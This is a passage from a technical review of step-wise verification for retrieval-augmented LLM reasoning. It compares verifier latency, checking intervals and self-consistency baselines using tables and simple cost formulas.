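The savings also depend on where the system adds new text. If it inserts a newly retrieved passage before the question, the server has to recompute everything after that passage, while adding the passage at the end preserves the cache.

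### Verifiers that write a lot

Caching reduces only the work of processing input. A model generates its output one token at a time, so even a small verifier is slow if its output is long. Jeon and colleagues measured how long different verifiers took to audit one finished Search-R1 run.

| Verifier | Seconds per run | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRail (0.5B) | 1.2–1.3 | 1,503 |
| GraphRail (4B) | 3.1–3.4 | 1,531 |
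| GraphRail (7B) | 4.1–4.6 | 1,532 |
| Self-RAG (7B) | 0.3–0.4 | 163 |
| IBM Granite (8B) | 0.2 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3–3.1 | 53 |

IBM Granite has 16 times as many parameters as GraphRail's smallest extractor, but it finished in about a sixth of the time because it wrote only a short verdict. GraphRail writes out all its triples, which takes longer but provides an explanation as well as a verdict. The smallest extractor seems the best choice, since the larger ones took much longer and were only slightly better at finding faulty runs.

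GPT-4.1-mini was slow even though it wrote little, perhaps because the researchers had to reach it over the internet.

Live checking may take longer than these figures suggest. When GraphRail audits a finished run, it can extract all the triples in parallel. During a live run, it has to wait for the agent to finish each step, and the agent then has to wait for feedback. Jeon and colleagues do not report how much time this adds.

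### How often to check

Checking less often saves verifier calls, but each rejection discards more steps. The earlier calculation compared checking every step with checking only the finished path, and it also works for intervals in between. Suppose a perfect verifier checks g steps at a time, and the model rewrites the whole block if any step is invalid. For a path of n steps, each valid with probability p, the model generates n/pᵍ steps and the verifier makes n/(g × pᵍ) checks on average. The table applies these formulas to a six-step path.

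| Check after every | p = 0.67: steps written | p = 0.67: checks | p = 0.95: steps written | p = 0.95: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 steps | 13.4 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 steps | 19.9 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 steps | 66.3 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 1.4 |

If a check takes as much work as writing a step, the weaker model does best with a check after every step. For the stronger model, checking every third step takes the least work, at about 9.3 units compared with 12.6 for checking every step. If the check is a lookup that takes almost no work, checking every step is most efficient for both models. A verifier that identifies the faulty step would make larger blocks more attractive, because the model could keep the steps before it.

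This fits the mathematics experiments described earlier, in which the strongest model did best with less frequent checks.

The best interval between checks may also depend on the kind of reasoning. *Graph of Verification* (2025) describes a method that checks single steps in well-structured tasks and larger blocks in ordinary-language reasoning, where steps are harder to separate. According to the paper, a verifier often struggles to judge a long chain all at once.

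Another way to save calls is to check only the steps most likely to be wrong. In SAFE, checking only the first three steps would have missed 41% of the errors that the verifier detected. The other 59% occurred in those three steps, but that share may partly reflect how short many paths are. If errors were spread evenly over a six-step path, half of them would fall in the first three steps.

None of these experiments tests a system that checks only uncertain steps against a knowledge source. BAR comes closest, because it searches more in uncertain cases, but it still verifies every step.

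### Giving whole-path generation the same budget

Comparing a system that makes ten calls with a model that makes one does not show whether checking is the best use of the nine extra calls. The model could instead use them to write several complete chains of reasoning and give the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. None of the step-wise experiments described here compares checking with self-consistency using the same number of calls, tokens or seconds, so it is unknown whether checking each step would do better in an equal comparison.

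The closest evidence is in Luo and colleagues' comparison of hit rates, where all four methods used ChatGPT.

| Method | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought, no graph | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Self-consistency, no graph | 83.5 | 56.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 76.2 | 57.6 |
| GCR | 92.6 | 72.7 |

Self-consistency beat Think-on-Graph on WebQSP and nearly matched it on CWQ, without using a graph. But Luo and colleagues do not report how many chains it used, and they took the Think-on-Graph scores from that system's own paper. A single chain of thought scored 9 to 11 points lower in that paper than in Luo and colleagues' table, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed. Think-on-Graph gained 14 points on WebQSP and 19 on CWQ over the single chain in its own paper, while self-consistency gained 10 and 8.5 over the single chain in Luo and colleagues' table.

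A fairer comparison would be with a method that also has access to the graph. In the timing comparison, one answer based on a similarity search took 330 input tokens and was more accurate than Think-on-Graph, which took 7,069. A system could use that many tokens to produce about 21 similarity-search answers and take a vote, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

Other experiments match only part of the computation. The medical verifier Med-TIV was compared with a plain vote over the same number of chains, but the verifier's own calls were extra. Chen and colleagues gave versions of BAR the same search budget and found that choosing links only by how well sources supported them did more harm than removing verification. That budget covers graph queries and selections but not the verifier's calls.

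Repeated sampling can run its chains in parallel, so ten need not take ten times as long as one, and the chains share a prompt, so prefix caching works well. But a vote counts only the final answers, so the winning answer can still come with an invented step. An equal-budget test would therefore have to count unsupported steps as well as correct answers.
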